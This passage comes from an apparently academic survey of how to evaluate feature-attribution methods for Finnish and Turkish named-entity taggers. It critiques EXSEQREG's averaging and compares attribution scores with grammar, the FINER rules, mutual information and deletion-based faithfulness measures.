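The published ranking for Turkish locations has this pattern, with Prop first and A3sg (180th of 181 tags) and Noun (last) even lower than the locative. The tagger may therefore use the locative as evidence for a location despite its low rank. However, the offset cannot fully explain the rankings, since A3sg ranks 2nd for organisations and Noun ranks 2nd for persons.

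The offset may also help explain why the rare tag Almost ranks high for locations. If the offset has made most averages negative, a tag with a slightly positive average will rank near the top. The other explanation is that deleting Almost changes the tagger's choice of analysis, and the ranks alone are not enough to tell which is correct.

### An unclear standardisation

There is a further difficulty in the way Güngör and colleagues describe the averaging. For each tag and each entity type $k$, they compute a mean $\mu_k$ and a spread $\sigma_k$ of the scores, subtract the mean from every score, divide by the spread and average the results:

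$$\hat\mu_k = \frac{1}{N_k}\sum \frac{e - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}$$

Here $N_k$ is the number of regions of type $k$. The tags are then ranked by $\hat\mu_k$. The formula does not specify which regions the sums cover, and that choice completely changes the result.

| Possible calculation | Value on which the ranking would depend |
|---|---|
| All sums cover the regions of type $k$ | Zero for every tag |
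| All sums cover the whole corpus, but the divisor is still $N_k$ | A negative multiple of $\mu_k/\sigma_k$, which reverses the order |
| Mean and spread come from the whole corpus, the last average from the regions of type $k$ | How far the tag's scores in those regions lie above its usual score |
| The ranking uses $\mu_k/\sigma_k$ directly | The tag's mean score relative to its spread |

The most natural interpretation of the formula gives zero for every tag, because scores measured from their own mean always average to zero. This interpretation cannot have produced the published ranks. The thesis repeats the equations without clarifying which interpretation was intended.

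The histogram of standardised Case=Ine scores for locations suggests that the mean and standard deviation were calculated over the whole corpus. Güngör and colleagues point to a concentration around 7.94, which they call a significant portion of the values. At most one value in 64 can lie that many standard deviations above the mean of its own group, but a larger share could if the mean and standard deviation came from all Finnish regions, of which locations make up only 8 per cent.

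If the ranking used $\mu_k/\sigma_k$, it would mostly reflect how common a tag is. Suppose a tag occurs in a share $p$ of the regions and always receives the same score there. The ratio of its mean to its standard deviation is then $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, or the negative of this if the score is negative, regardless of the score's size. A tag found in 90 per cent of regions gets 3 or −3 even if its scores are tiny, while a tag found in 1 per cent gets 0.1 or −0.1 even if its scores are large.

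Güngör and colleagues chose standardised averages so that tags such as Case=Nom, the nominative, would not look important merely because they are common. But common tags still appear at both ends of their Finnish ranking. Number=Sing and Degree=Pos, which marks the basic form of an adjective, are in the top ten or the bottom ten for all ten classes, and Case=Nom is for nine. The tagger may rely on these tags more than on others, but the averaging could produce the same pattern even if it does not.

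Another inconsistency concerns the sign of the scores. For a comparison with corpus statistics, Güngör and colleagues say they select the ten tags with the highest values for each entity type. But their ten for Turkish locations include Loc, which they rank 177th, and their ten for Finnish organisations include the tags they rank 87th, 88th and 89th of 89. Selecting by absolute value would explain this, but they don't describe doing so. If they did, the locative ranks low because its average is strongly negative, not because its influence is weak.

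### Interactions and the kernel width

Every linear surrogate has one coefficient per feature, so even one with an intercept and a clear averaging rule cannot represent a tagger in which the effect of one cue depends on another.

The three small taggers from the discussion of Shapley values show this. They agree on words with both cues (0.9) or neither (0.1) and differ only on words with one. Suppose we run each tagger on all four combinations and fit a linear model with an intercept, multiplying the weight of a combination by $q$ for every cue it lacks. With $q = 1$ all combinations count equally, like a very wide kernel, and with a small $q$ the ones near the original dominate. The scores of each cue are then:

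| Tagger | Equal weights ($q = 1$) | $q = 0.5$ | $q = 0.1$ | Single removal, sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either cue is enough | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.07 | 0 |
| The cues add up | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Both cues are necessary | 0.40 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.80 |

When the regression weights all the changed inputs equally, the three taggers get identical scores. As the neighbourhood shrinks, the scores approach the effects of single removals. The first tagger's score can be anything between 0 and 0.4, depending on the neighbourhood's width, which has nothing to do with the tagger. Each value correctly describes the best linear fit for its own weights, so we have to decide which changes to the input matter before we can ask which width gives the true score.

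EXSEQREG needs no width setting, because it considers only single removals. It therefore never removes two interchangeable tags together, a limitation it shares with the last column of the table. The published equation worsens this problem. Scores of 0.1, −0.1 and −0.1 could come from a region with two useless tags, or from one in which the last two tags are strong evidence but each can replace the other.

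### Features that disappear together

Regression also cannot separate the contributions of two features that a method always removes together. Suppose a Finnish tagger uses VerbForm=Fin but ignores Mood=Ind, which never occurs without it, and a method removes both tags or neither. Their columns in the regression are then identical. A ridge penalty splits their joint contribution equally, because two equal coefficients have a smaller sum of squares than any other pair with the same total. If the joint contribution is 0.4, each tag gets a score of about 0.2, even though the tagger ignores Mood=Ind.

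EXSEQREG removes different tags separately, so it avoids this for Mood=Ind and VerbForm=Fin. But it deletes all copies of a tag in a region together, so Number=Sing gets a single score for the three words of "Amazon Web Services". The tagger may respond to the tag on only one of those words, but the score cannot show which one.

When LIMSSE samples pieces of a long text, about 71 per cent of the pieces that contain a given word also contain the next one, except near the ends of the text. The regression can separate the two words only by using the remaining pieces, so their individual scores are less certain than their sum.

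### Differences between runs

Methods that draw random samples can give different scores each time they run. How much the scores vary depends on how well a linear model fits the tagger. If the effects of the cues add up and the regression has no penalty, every sufficiently varied sample gives the same coefficients. If the cues interact, the linear model makes errors that differ from sample to sample.

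For the tagger in which either cue is enough, suppose a method keeps each cue with probability one half and takes $N$ equally weighted samples. The score of 0.4 then has a standard error of about $0.4/\sqrt{N}$, which is 0.04 for 100 samples and 0.007 for 3,000. Taking more samples reduces the noise, but it doesn't help us judge whether 0.4 is a useful number. The two cues have the same underlying score, so which one ranks first in any given run is random, however many samples we take.

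EXSEQREG involves no sampling when applied to the taggers, so its scores for a given tagger and sentence should be the same each time. Güngör and colleagues suggest choosing the removed features at random only for tasks with too many features to try them all. Repeating the calculation would be informative only for those tasks.

### Checking the approximation

Defenders of surrogate methods can point out that a surrogate is explicitly an approximation. It predicts the tagger's output for any combination of features, so one can compare its predictions with the tagger's actual outputs and report the error. A bare list of scores from another method may not allow this comparison.

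The check works well on the small taggers. With equal weights, the linear model perfectly fits the tagger whose cues add up. For each of the other two, it explains only two thirds of the variation in the outputs, a sign that the scores of 0.4 leave something out. The individual errors show what kind of interaction is missing. When either cue is enough, the linear model predicts a probability of 1.1 for a word with both, but the actual probability is 0.9. When both cues are necessary, it predicts 0.7, which is too low because it misses the extra boost from the combination.

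A small error is less reassuring if the surrogate was fitted only to single removals. A surrogate with an intercept and one coefficient per tag can reproduce $n$ single removals and the original sentence with zero error, whatever the tagger does when more than one tag is missing. A meaningful test needs changes that were not used in the fit, such as removing two tags at once.

Güngör and colleagues do not report how well their regression fits. For the region with effects of −0.5, 0 and 0, the published equation gives wrong predictions even for the inputs it was fitted to. It predicts a change of −0.1 for the original sentence, from which nothing has been removed, and a change of −0.3 for the removal that actually lowers the probability by 0.5. For the removal of the second and third tags together, it predicts a rise of 0.3, which would take a probability of 0.9 to an impossible 1.2.

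The version with an intercept and no penalty predicts no change for the same pair. One more run of the tagger would test this. If the probability stays the same, the two tags are probably irrelevant to this label. If it falls sharply, each tag had been compensating for the other, which their scores of zero didn't show.

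## Agreement with grammar, corpus statistics and other methods

We can check a surrogate's predictions against the tagger's own outputs, but Güngör and colleagues mainly compared their rankings with Finnish and Turkish grammar, hand-written rules for Finnish names and corpus statistics. None of these depends on the tagger, so it isn't obvious what we can learn about the tagger from a match.

### Finnish and Turkish grammar

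Finnish has six cases for place and movement, and four of them are among the seven highest-ranked tags for locations. The inessive ("in") is first, the elative ("from") fourth, the illative ("into") fifth and the adessive ("at" or "on") seventh. A random ranking of the 89 tags would put at least four of the six in the top seven only about once in 5,000 times.

Other ranks also fit the grammar. The essive, a case that Finnish uses in many expressions of time, ranks third for times. In Turkish, the possessive tag P3sg, which labels the "-u" in "Stadyumu'nda", ranks 2nd of 181 for locations and 4th for organisations but 169th for persons. Güngör and colleagues expected the low rank for persons because the suffix never attaches to personal names.

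It is less clear what result would have counted as a failure. The inessive and illative cases rank 89th and 87th for dates, and the researchers consider these low ranks natural because both cases express location. But Finnish also puts months in the inessive ("tammikuussa" means "in January"), so a high rank would have been just as easy to justify. The researchers also describe the lowest-ranked tags as either unrelated to the entity type or in conflict with its meaning, and most tags fit one of those descriptions.

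The Finnish ranking has 890 positions and the Turkish one has 543, so anyone could find some that make sense. The discussion of the Turkish ranking covers the proper-noun tag, two possessives and the odd tag Almost. It leaves out the locative, which ranks 177th for locations, a clear failure by the standard applied to Finnish. Listing the expected ranks before anyone had seen the scores would have made the test stricter.

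A match that isn't due to luck could still have more than one explanation. In the tagger's training corpus, place names often have these cases. A faithful method would rank the cases high if the tagger relied on them, but a method whose averages partly reflect how often each tag occurs with each type might also do so. The published description of the averaging does not rule this out.

### The FINER rules

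For Finnish, the researchers also tried a more systematic comparison with FINER, an entity tagger that consists of rules written by linguists. One rule accepts any singular word in the inessive, illative or elative case that is labelled as a geographical name, such as "Kiinassa" ("in China"). More general rules refer to simple ones like this one, and each entity type has one top-level rule.

Güngör and colleagues started from each top rule and followed the references for up to four steps. They counted any morphological tag they reached as relevant to that entity type. They then checked whether EXSEQREG had marked the same tags as important, using 19 tags and the five entity types with more than 1,000 occurrences. F1 was highest for locations, at 73.68 per cent, and lowest for times, at 18.18 per cent.

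These figures are hard to judge without a baseline, and the paper gives none. We can calculate two from its counts. One is the number of shared tags we would expect if EXSEQREG had picked as many tags at random. The other is the F1 of a rule that marks all 19 tags as important for every type.

| Entity type | Tags EXSEQREG marked | Tags in the FINER rules | Shared tags | Shared tags expected by chance | F1 of EXSEQREG (%) | F1 of marking all 19 tags (%) |
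|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Location | 7 | 12 | 7 | 4.4 | 73.68 | 77.4 |
| Organisation | 5 | 10 | 4 | 2.6 | 53.33 | 69.0 |
| Person | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2.9 | 53.33 | 59.3 |
| Product | 6 | 8 | 2 | 2.5 | 28.57 | 59.3 |
| Time | 8 | 3 | 1 | 1.3 | 18.18 | 27.3 |

Marking every tag gives a higher F1 than EXSEQREG for all five types, partly because F1 favours marking many tags when many are relevant. Comparison with chance is fairer to EXSEQREG, which found 18 shared tags where random picks would find about 14. Most of that advantage comes from locations, where it matched all seven. Random picks would do this with a probability of about 1.6 per cent, though the location result is also the best of five.

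The paper's total row doesn't equal the sum of the five rows above it. Those rows contain 95 decisions (19 tags for each of five types), but the total contains 114. The 19 extra decisions include no hits and probably belong to a sixth type that the table omits. The printed overall F1 is 43.37 per cent, while the five visible rows give 48.6 per cent.

Some of the mismatches come from how FINER's rules are written and what EXSEQREG scores, not from the tagger. Two of the three tags that EXSEQREG wrongly marked for persons, one for colloquial style and one for the third person, do not occur in the FINER rules. Common tags such as the genitive and the plural count as relevant for nearly every entity type because they appear in basic rules that nearly every type refers to. FINER can also look at neighbouring words, whereas EXSEQREG scores only tags inside the name. For example, one FINER location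 rule accepts a geographical name in the genitive only if the next word is a place name in the inessive, illative or elative.

The matches aren't independent evidence either. The Finnish corpus's manual labels were checked with FINER, so FINER may have influenced the labels the tagger learned from. Even if it didn't, its rules describe how linguists would recognise a Finnish place name, and a neural tagger may do this differently.

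### Mutual information

Corpus statistics avoid the need for a linguist's judgement. For each tag and entity type, Güngör and colleagues calculated the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Let $L$ be 1 if a region has the type in question and 0 otherwise, and let $M$ be 1 if the region contains the tag. The mutual information is

$$I(L;M) = \sum_{a,b \in \{0,1\}} P(L=a, M=b)\,\log\frac{P(L=a, M=b)}{P(L=a)\,P(M=b)}.$$

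The mutual information between a tag and a type is zero if the tag is equally common in regions with and without the type. The researchers compared the ten tags with the highest mutual information for each type with the ten that EXSEQREG rated most important. The overlap ranged from 30 per cent for Finnish events to 70 per cent for a Finnish class of miscellaneous names, and averaged about half in both languages.

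Two random lists of ten would share about 11 per cent of their tags in Finnish and 6 per cent in Turkish. Only the result for events could easily be due to chance, since two random Finnish lists share three or more tags about 8 per cent of the time.

But random lists are a weak baseline, because mutual information favours common tags. Mutual information can't exceed the uncertainty about the tag, which is 1 bit for a tag found in half of all regions and 0.08 bits for a tag found in one region in a hundred. EXSEQREG's averages may favour common tags too. Four common tags (singular, plural, nominative and the basic form of adjectives) account for 24 of the 49 matches in Finnish. Two lists that both favour common tags would overlap by more than 11 per cent even if the tagger ignored morphology.

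Frequency may also explain why many scores lie close to zero. Güngör and colleagues found this cluster when they plotted the scores of all tags, but not when they plotted only the 20 tags with the highest mutual information. They attribute the difference to the link between the scores and mutual information. But a tag gets a score of zero in every region that lacks it, so a rare tag's scores cluster near zero whatever the tagger does, and rare tags also have low mutual information.

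A more basic limitation is that the calculation uses only the corpus, so it would give the same list of informative tags for a tagger whose only input is letters. If proper-noun tags and capital letters always occur together, they have identical mutual information with locations, even if the tagger uses only the capitals. Mutual information also doesn't show whether a tag indicates a location or rules one out, so the comparison can't test whether a score has the right sign.

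There is still reason to expect some overlap from faithful scores, since a successful tagger must use some informative features. To measure how much of the overlap comes from the tagger, one could shuffle the tags among the words of the training data, train a new tagger and compute its scores. The tags would be as common as before, but the new tagger would have no reason to rely on them. If its scores still overlapped by half with the original mutual information list, the overlap would not be evidence about the tagger.

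### Endings inside a word

A match with grammar is more informative when the tagger has few other cues. In *Explaining Character-Aware Neural Networks for Word-Level Prediction*, Godin, Demuynck and colleagues (2018) studied taggers that predict a word's morphological features from its letters alone. They trained a bidirectional LSTM and a convolutional network, which looks for short patterns of letters, on Finnish, Spanish and Swedish. The taggers predicted on average 89 to 95 per cent of the features correctly, compared with 70 to 82 per cent for always choosing the most common value.

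To score letters, they used contextual decomposition, which follows a chosen set of letters through the network. It splits every intermediate value $z$ into a part $\beta$ that comes from those letters and a part $\gamma$ that comes from everything else:

$$z = \beta + \gamma$$

Sums are easy to split this way. For a non-linear step, the method averages over the orders in which the parts could be added, much as Shapley values do. The two parts always add up to the right total, but the division between them is approximate. The letters' score for a label is the final $\beta$ multiplied by that label's weights.

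The researchers compared these scores with segmentations made by linguists. For example, in the Spanish word "económicas" ("economic"), the letter "a" marks the feminine and "s" the plural. The segmentations covered 278 pairs of word and feature for Finnish, 340 for Spanish and 137 for Swedish. For each pair, the method ranked all strings of neighbouring letters as long as the marked segment. The correct segment came first or second in 76 to 93 per cent of cases, depending on the language and the network. When the method could choose any letters, neighbouring or not, the figure was still above 67 per cent for Spanish and Swedish and above 50 per cent for Finnish.

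This is much better than chance. In a word of ten letters, two random guesses would find a single marked letter 20 per cent of the time, and a random choice among all possible pairs would find two marked neighbours 4 per cent of the time. However, the test gives the method the length of the right answer, and it does not compare the method with a rule that always picks the end of the word, where many of these segments are.

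In some of these cases, the scores pass a real test. If the final "s" is the only sign that a Spanish adjective is plural, and the tagger recognises plurals it has never seen, then it must respond to the "s". A method that gave the letter a low score would be suspect. This reasoning does not apply to the joint Turkish tagger, which receives the locative in several forms.

A mismatch between scores and grammar is hard to interpret when several cues are available, even in this simple setting. The Finnish word "olivat" ("were") marks the past tense with "i". The convolutional network's highest score went to the "i", but the LSTM's went to the "v", although it predicted the past tense correctly. The "v" begins the third person plural ending "vat", and Godin and colleagues found that the LSTM often combines the two endings. The LSTM may have learned the combination, or the decomposition may have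 divided the score wrongly between the characters.

The result also depends on which description of the grammar one uses. For feminine Spanish words, high scores often went to "ad" and "ió", as in "ciudad" ("city") and "precisión" ("precision"). The manual segmentation assigns the feminine to "a", but a separate study of Spanish nouns lists "d" and "ión" as typical feminine endings. In Swedish, the networks often relied on "na", which linguists don't count as a plural suffix but which only occurs after one. These patterns would be mistakes if only the suffix that marks the feature counts, but sensible generalisations if typical endings count too.

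### Subwords and morphemes

Current Turkish models receive subwords, whose boundaries often differ from those of morphemes (roots and endings). Yağız and Horasan (2026), in *Beyond the Token*, propose to convert scores from one unit to the other. Their method, MAFEX, runs a morphological analyser, assigns each subword to a morpheme and adds up the subwords' scores. It then mixes this sum with the effect of blanking out the whole morpheme:

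$$S_k = 0.7 \sum_{j \in k} \phi_j + 0.3\,\bigl[F(x) - F(x \text{ without } k)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_j$ is the integrated-gradients score of subword $j$, and $F$ is the model's output. For example, the model receives the word "gelemedim" ("I could not come") as "gel", "e", "me" and "dim". MAFEX adds the scores of "e" and "me" to get a score for "eme", which expresses inability.

Yağız and Horasan prove that adding scores preserves completeness, because each subword belongs to exactly one morpheme. But the proof covers only the sum, and the mixture is not complete in general, because single removal effects are not complete. Assigning each subword to one morpheme means that MAFEX can merge subwords but not split them. For example, it cannot separate the past tense from the first person in "dim", which contains both. Merging can also hide opposite effects. If "e" has a score of 0.3 and "me" has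 −0.3, the morpheme gets zero.

The evaluation uses 20 Turkish examples, each with one morpheme annotated as the most responsible for the prediction, such as the negation marker for negative sentiment. A method succeeds if its highest score falls on that morpheme. Averaged over four language models, MAFEX succeeded in 91.25 per cent of cases and integrated gradients on subwords in 13.75 per cent. SHAP succeeded in 8.75 per cent, as did DeepLIFT, a related method that compares the network's activations with those for a baseline input.

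As a control, Yağız and Horasan grouped the subwords with random boundaries. The success rate was 55 per cent, higher than any subword method achieved on any of the four models. So 41.25 of the 77.5 points that separate MAFEX from integrated gradients appear without correct morpheme boundaries. The remaining 36.25 points could come from the boundaries or from the blanking step, which the random groups seem not to have included. The researchers do not report separate figures for these two factors. Each model was tested on 20 examples, so a single example changes its success rate by 5 points.

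The larger problem is that annotators chose the key morpheme from their knowledge of Turkish, so the test measures plausibility. A method that always highlighted the negation would do well on such examples even if the model ignored it. Also, none of the four models is a tagger.

Morphemes may still be the better unit for some questions. To find out whether an entity tagger depends on case endings, researchers need a score for the ending, however the tokenizer divided it. But they should choose morphemes because they suit the question, not because the results look more like grammar, since every highlight has a grammatical name when every unit is a root or an ending.

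Altinok draws a conclusion about use from this kind of agreement. She trained Turkish models on subwords that follow morpheme boundaries and displayed their attribution scores as coloured text. In her entity recognition example, the colours highlight dates, apostrophes and case markers. She concludes that the models follow a coherent strategy, in which roots supply rough meaning and frequent endings supply the decisive cues, and adds that this fits her experiments with smaller vocabularies. Her interpretation is reasonable, given how Turkish writes case endings on names. But a few sensible examples cannot show how often the colours would look wrong, or whether removing the highlighted endings would change any label.

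### Agreement between methods

Attribution scores can also be judged against those from a second attribution method. In 2019, Jain and Wallace argued that attention weights, which determine how much each position in a network draws on the others, do not explain predictions, partly because they correlate weakly with established attribution scores. Other researchers then cited higher correlations as evidence that they had made attention more faithful.

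In *A Song of (Dis)agreement*, Neely, Schouten and colleagues (2022) tested whether five established methods agree with one another when applied to a bidirectional LSTM and to DistilBERT, a small transformer, on film reviews and pairs of sentences. They measured agreement by Kendall's $\tau$, which is the number of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1.

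For DistilBERT, the correlation between LIME and integrated gradients ranged from 0.11 to 0.29 across datasets. Two approximations of SHAP, which are supposed to estimate the same quantity, correlated at only 0.04 to 0.18. Correlations between the same two methods were higher for the LSTM, at 0.50 and 0.65 on film reviews and 0.21 to 0.33 on sentence pairs. Neely and colleagues argue that if the established methods disagree this much, it makes little sense to expect a new method to agree with them.

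They also object that rank correlation can be low even when explanations look alike. In one review, most of the methods highlighted roughly the same words, yet the average correlation was 0.01. For example, if two methods rank the same three words of a 20-word sentence at the top, in the same order, but order the other 17 at random, they are sure to agree on only 54 of the 190 pairs of words. The expected $\tau$ is therefore about 0.28, even though the methods agree completely about the words that matter. Their other objection is that there may be no single correct ranking for the methods to find.

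Sarpong and Commey refine that last point, arguing that disagreement between two methods is informative only if they share a baseline, a definition of a missing feature and a way of altering the input. Otherwise the methods measure different things and need not agree, as with the removal effects and Shapley values of two interchangeable cues. The survey therefore recommends checking that both methods explain the same output and score the same units before looking for an error.

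Part of the disagreement comes from biases in the methods themselves. In *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024) applied six methods to one DistilBERT model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, and took the four words or word pieces that each method scored highest. About 10 per cent of those from integrated gradients were punctuation marks. The model can't have used these as a shortcut, since nearly every example contains two full stops.

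The methods often chose different words from the same phrase. In nearly 2,000 determiner-noun phrases, such as "the ships", plain gradients almost always selected the noun. In 46 per cent of those cases, gradients multiplied by the input selected the determiner. Since the model was the same, the difference must come from the methods. When Kamp and colleagues counted whole phrases instead of single words, average agreement rose from 0.61 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 means two methods share nothing. Random selections gave 0.54 and 0.57, so the improvement is real but modest.

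Comparing phrases would not help with the stadium example, because the locative tag, the proper-noun tag and the letters "nda" all belong to the same word, and the question is which of them the tagger used. Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a modifier instead of the main word may matter more in other tasks.

They also argue, cautiously, that a result is more likely to be correct if several methods reach it by different means. They therefore suspect that integrated gradients and gradients multiplied by the input were among the less faithful methods, because these two often agreed with the other methods no more than with a randomly shuffled version of their own scores.

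The argument requires the methods to make independent errors, and many do not. One of the SHAP approximations builds on integrated gradients, and the two correlated at up to 0.97 in the LSTM experiments. LIME and EXSEQREG both delete features, and the unfamiliar inputs this creates could skew both in the same direction. The methods that agreed most with one another also selected the same kinds of words as human annotators. That could mean they found what the model used, or only that they all tend to select nouns.

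A more direct test is to measure the effect of changing a feature. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to features extracted from a model's internal activity, compared the rankings with measured effects instead of with other methods, and found that they differed. The study also found that scores can be better either at showing the direction of an effect or at identifying which features matter most, depending on whether they describe one input or a whole dataset. Agreement between two rankings would not reveal that difference.

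### What a mismatch can reveal

Comparisons with grammar are still useful because a surprising result can expose an error. Suppose that faithful scores for a good tagger match the grammar 80 per cent of the time, and that unfaithful scores, which partly follow the corpus, match it 60 per cent of the time. If we start with a 50 per cent probability that the scores are faithful, a match raises it only to 57 per cent, while a mismatch lowers it to 33 per cent. These percentages are invented, but a mismatch shifts the probability more than a match does whenever faithful scores usually match the grammar and unfaithful ones often do too.

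The tag Almost is a good example. Güngör and colleagues considered how deleting a tag affects the tagger's choice of analysis because Almost ranked unexpectedly high. If the ranking had met all their expectations, they would have had no reason to look for such an effect.

A mismatch doesn't reveal its cause. If the Turkish locative ranks low because the tagger relies on the letters instead, the expectation was wrong, not the scores. The tagger could also have learned a poor rule from the faulty analyses in its corpus, or the regression or the averaging could have given a low rank to a tag that does contribute. Averaging the raw removal effects for Turkish locations would help to separate these cases. If deleting Loc clearly lowers the probability of a location, the ranking is wrong. If deleting it changes almost nothing, the tagger can probably do without the tag.

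## Deletion and retraining tests

Deleting Loc from every Turkish location would test the rank of a single tag. Deletion tests extend this check to a whole ranking. If an attribution method has found the features a tagger relies on, removing the highest-scored features should change the output more than removing others. Retraining tests also remove the features from the training data and train a new tagger without them.

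### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Most deletion tests use two measures that DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined for text classifiers. Let $m(x)_j$ be the probability that the model gives to its predicted label $j$ for the input $x$, and let $r$ be the set of highest-scored features. Then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j.$$

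Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when we remove the chosen features, so a high value is good. Sufficiency is the fall when we keep only those features, so a low value is good.

The Turkish word "Moda'da" ("in Moda") has the tags Noun, Prop, A3sg, Pnon and Loc. Suppose a tagger always receives the word's spelling, and gives "location" a probability of 0.90 when it also receives both Prop and Loc, 0.70 with Prop alone, 0.50 with Loc alone and 0.20 with neither. The other three tags have no effect. One attribution method gives its two highest scores to Prop and Loc, and another gives its two highest to Prop and Noun.

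| Two highest-scored tags | Probability without them | Probability with only them | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prop, Loc | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Prop, Noun | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average of all ten possible pairs | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.25 | 0.39 |

The last row gives the average score of a random ranking. A deletion test needs this baseline because removing features usually lowers the probability, whichever ones we choose. The baseline must be averaged over many draws or many words, since a single random draw has a one in ten chance of picking the best pair.

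DeYoung and colleagues compared attribution scores with a random baseline averaged over ten runs, and attention weights sometimes did little better than the baseline. On sentence pairs in which one sentence may follow from the other, LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.44, against 0.08 for random scores. Attention weights were slightly better than random on comprehensiveness (0.11) but worse on sufficiency (0.58 against 0.49), where lower is better. On a fact-checking dataset, attention scored almost the same as random on both measures. On film reviews, attention agreed with human highlights better than LIME did, but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.19 against 0.13), so the deletion test measures something other than plausibility.

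Sufficiency is harder to interpret than comprehensiveness because it also depends on the features left out. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025) measured the sufficiency of words that people had highlighted. In one film review, the highlighted words "the greatest family-oriented" alone gave the positive label a higher probability than the full sentence did, so the other words must have lowered it. With the same highlights, average sufficiency was positive across tasks for BERT and mostly negative for ModernBERT, a newer transformer. The difference must come from how the models treat the other words or their absence.

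### Normalised and soft versions

Both measures need a cut-off for how many features count as highest-scored. DeYoung and colleagues average over several, removing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. These steps suit long documents, but the first three amount to less than one tag of "Moda'da". For tags it makes more sense to remove one feature at a time until none is left and to average the losses:

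$$\text{AOPC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[f(x) - f(x \setminus r_{1:i})\bigr]$$

AOPC stands for "area over the perturbation curve", $N$ is the number of features, and $r_{1:i}$ are the first $i$ features in the ranking.

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that the AOPC depends on the model as well as on the ranking. The three small taggers with two cues are an example. Each gives a location a score of 0.9 with both cues and 0.1 with neither, and the cues are interchangeable, so neither order is better than the other. But the first removal lowers the score by 0 if either cue is enough, 0.4 if the cues add up, and 0.8 if both are necessary, so the AOPC is 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8. Someone comparing these values might conclude that the third tagger has the most faithful explanation, although all three explanations are equally good.

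Edin and colleagues found differences of this size in real models. On short Yelp reviews, the highest AOPC that any order of words could reach averaged about 0.3 for one transformer and 0.8 for another. A score of 0.25 would be nearly perfect for the first and poor for the second. They propose to rescale each score between the lowest and highest values possible for that model and input:

$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}{\text{AOPC}_{\max} - \text{AOPC}_{\min}}$$

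For "Moda'da", the best deletion order starts with Prop and Loc and has an AOPC of 0.64, while the worst leaves Loc and Prop until last and has an AOPC of 0.18. A ranking that starts with Prop, Noun and Loc gets 0.58, which becomes 0.87 when rescaled so that the worst order scores 0 and the best scores 1. When all the features are interchangeable, the best and worst orders have the same AOPC, so the normalised score is undefined.

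In their experiments with twelve models and eight attribution methods, normalisation often changed which model seemed to have the most faithful explanations, but it hardly changed the ranking of methods within one model. On a news-topic dataset, for example, the Kendall correlation between comprehensiveness rankings before and after normalisation was only 0.25 for models, compared with 0.90 for methods. The raw measure is therefore adequate for choosing a method for the Turkish tagger, but not for claiming that scores are more faithful for Turkish than for Finnish.

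Finding the limits for a long text takes a lot of computation, so Edin and colleagues approximate them with a search that keeps only the most promising orders. For a region with 12 tags, running the tagger once on each of the 4,096 subsets is enough to find both limits exactly, even though there are about 479 million orders.

The soft measures of Zhao and Aletras address a different weakness, which is that the standard measures treat all features above the cut-off alike. Two methods that pick the same two words therefore get the same result even if they rank those words differently. The soft measures erase part of each word's vector. Soft comprehensiveness erases most from the words with high scores, and soft sufficiency erases most from those with low scores. These measures need no cut-off, but the scores have to lie between 0 and 1. EXSEQREG's scores can be negative, so they would need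 converting first, and the conversion would affect the result.

Even soft comprehensiveness rated real attribution scores above random ones only about half the time. Ties may partly explain this, because both the soft and the standard version set negative losses to zero. A real and a random ranking can therefore both score zero, and the rate seems to count only cases where the real one scores higher. DeepLIFT beat random scores more often than the other four methods under soft comprehensiveness, but ranked second to last under the standard version.

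Published sufficiency scores also differ in direction. A lower score is better under the original definition, but Zhao and Aletras define sufficiency so that a higher score is better, as does *Agentic LLM reasoning in pediatric diabetes outcome prediction from multimodal medical records* (2026).

### Choices for a tagger

Existing benchmarks and tools for these tests mostly cover text classification, so applying deletion tests to a tagger requires several further decisions. None of the seven datasets in *ERASER* is for tagging, and Edin and colleagues and Zhao and Aletras also used classification data. Kamp and colleagues turned an entity recognition corpus into a classification task. For example, their models had to decide whether a sentence contains a person's name, and the words of the name served as the highlights.

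If the test may delete the tagged word itself, any method that ranks "Kiinassa" ("in China") first will do well, because a tagger can hardly recognise a place name it cannot see. This would not show whether the method had identified the right property of the word. It seems better to keep the word and test its tags, and to test the surrounding words separately.

EXSEQREG scores only the tags inside a name, while LIME can also score words elsewhere in the sentence. A fair comparison uses only the features that both can score. The random baseline must draw from the same set, because a fall in probability after removing cited features might come from how many were removed rather than which ones. The study of diabetes records controls for this by removing random features from the same pool that the model could have cited.

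The target matters just as much. In the earlier example of a tagger that drops an entity, removing one feature lowered the probability of a location from 0.83 to 0.26 when "no entity" was an option, but left it unchanged when that option was excluded. The same feature in the same tagger would therefore have a comprehensiveness of 0.57 in the first case and zero in the second. The test should also include names the tagger labeled incorrectly, since a faithful method has to explain errors too.

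Averages can hide results for rare labels. The Finnish data contain 9,101 organisations, 2,040 locations and 93 events. If every region counts equally, organisations make up 36 per cent of the average and events less than half a per cent, so a method could fail on every event without visibly changing the average. Weighting every class equally instead lets the unexplained class OUTSIDE, which has only five regions, determine a tenth of the result. Reporting each class separately, with its number of regions, avoids both problems.

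### The circularity objection

A method that scores features by removing them has an advantage in a deletion test. If the test removes only one feature, no other method can score higher, because this method has already found the feature whose removal lowers the probability most. This applies to EXSEQREG, which ranks the tags within a region by the effect of removing each one alone. Edin and colleagues mention the criticism that deletion measures are themselves attribution methods and may only measure how similar another method is to them.

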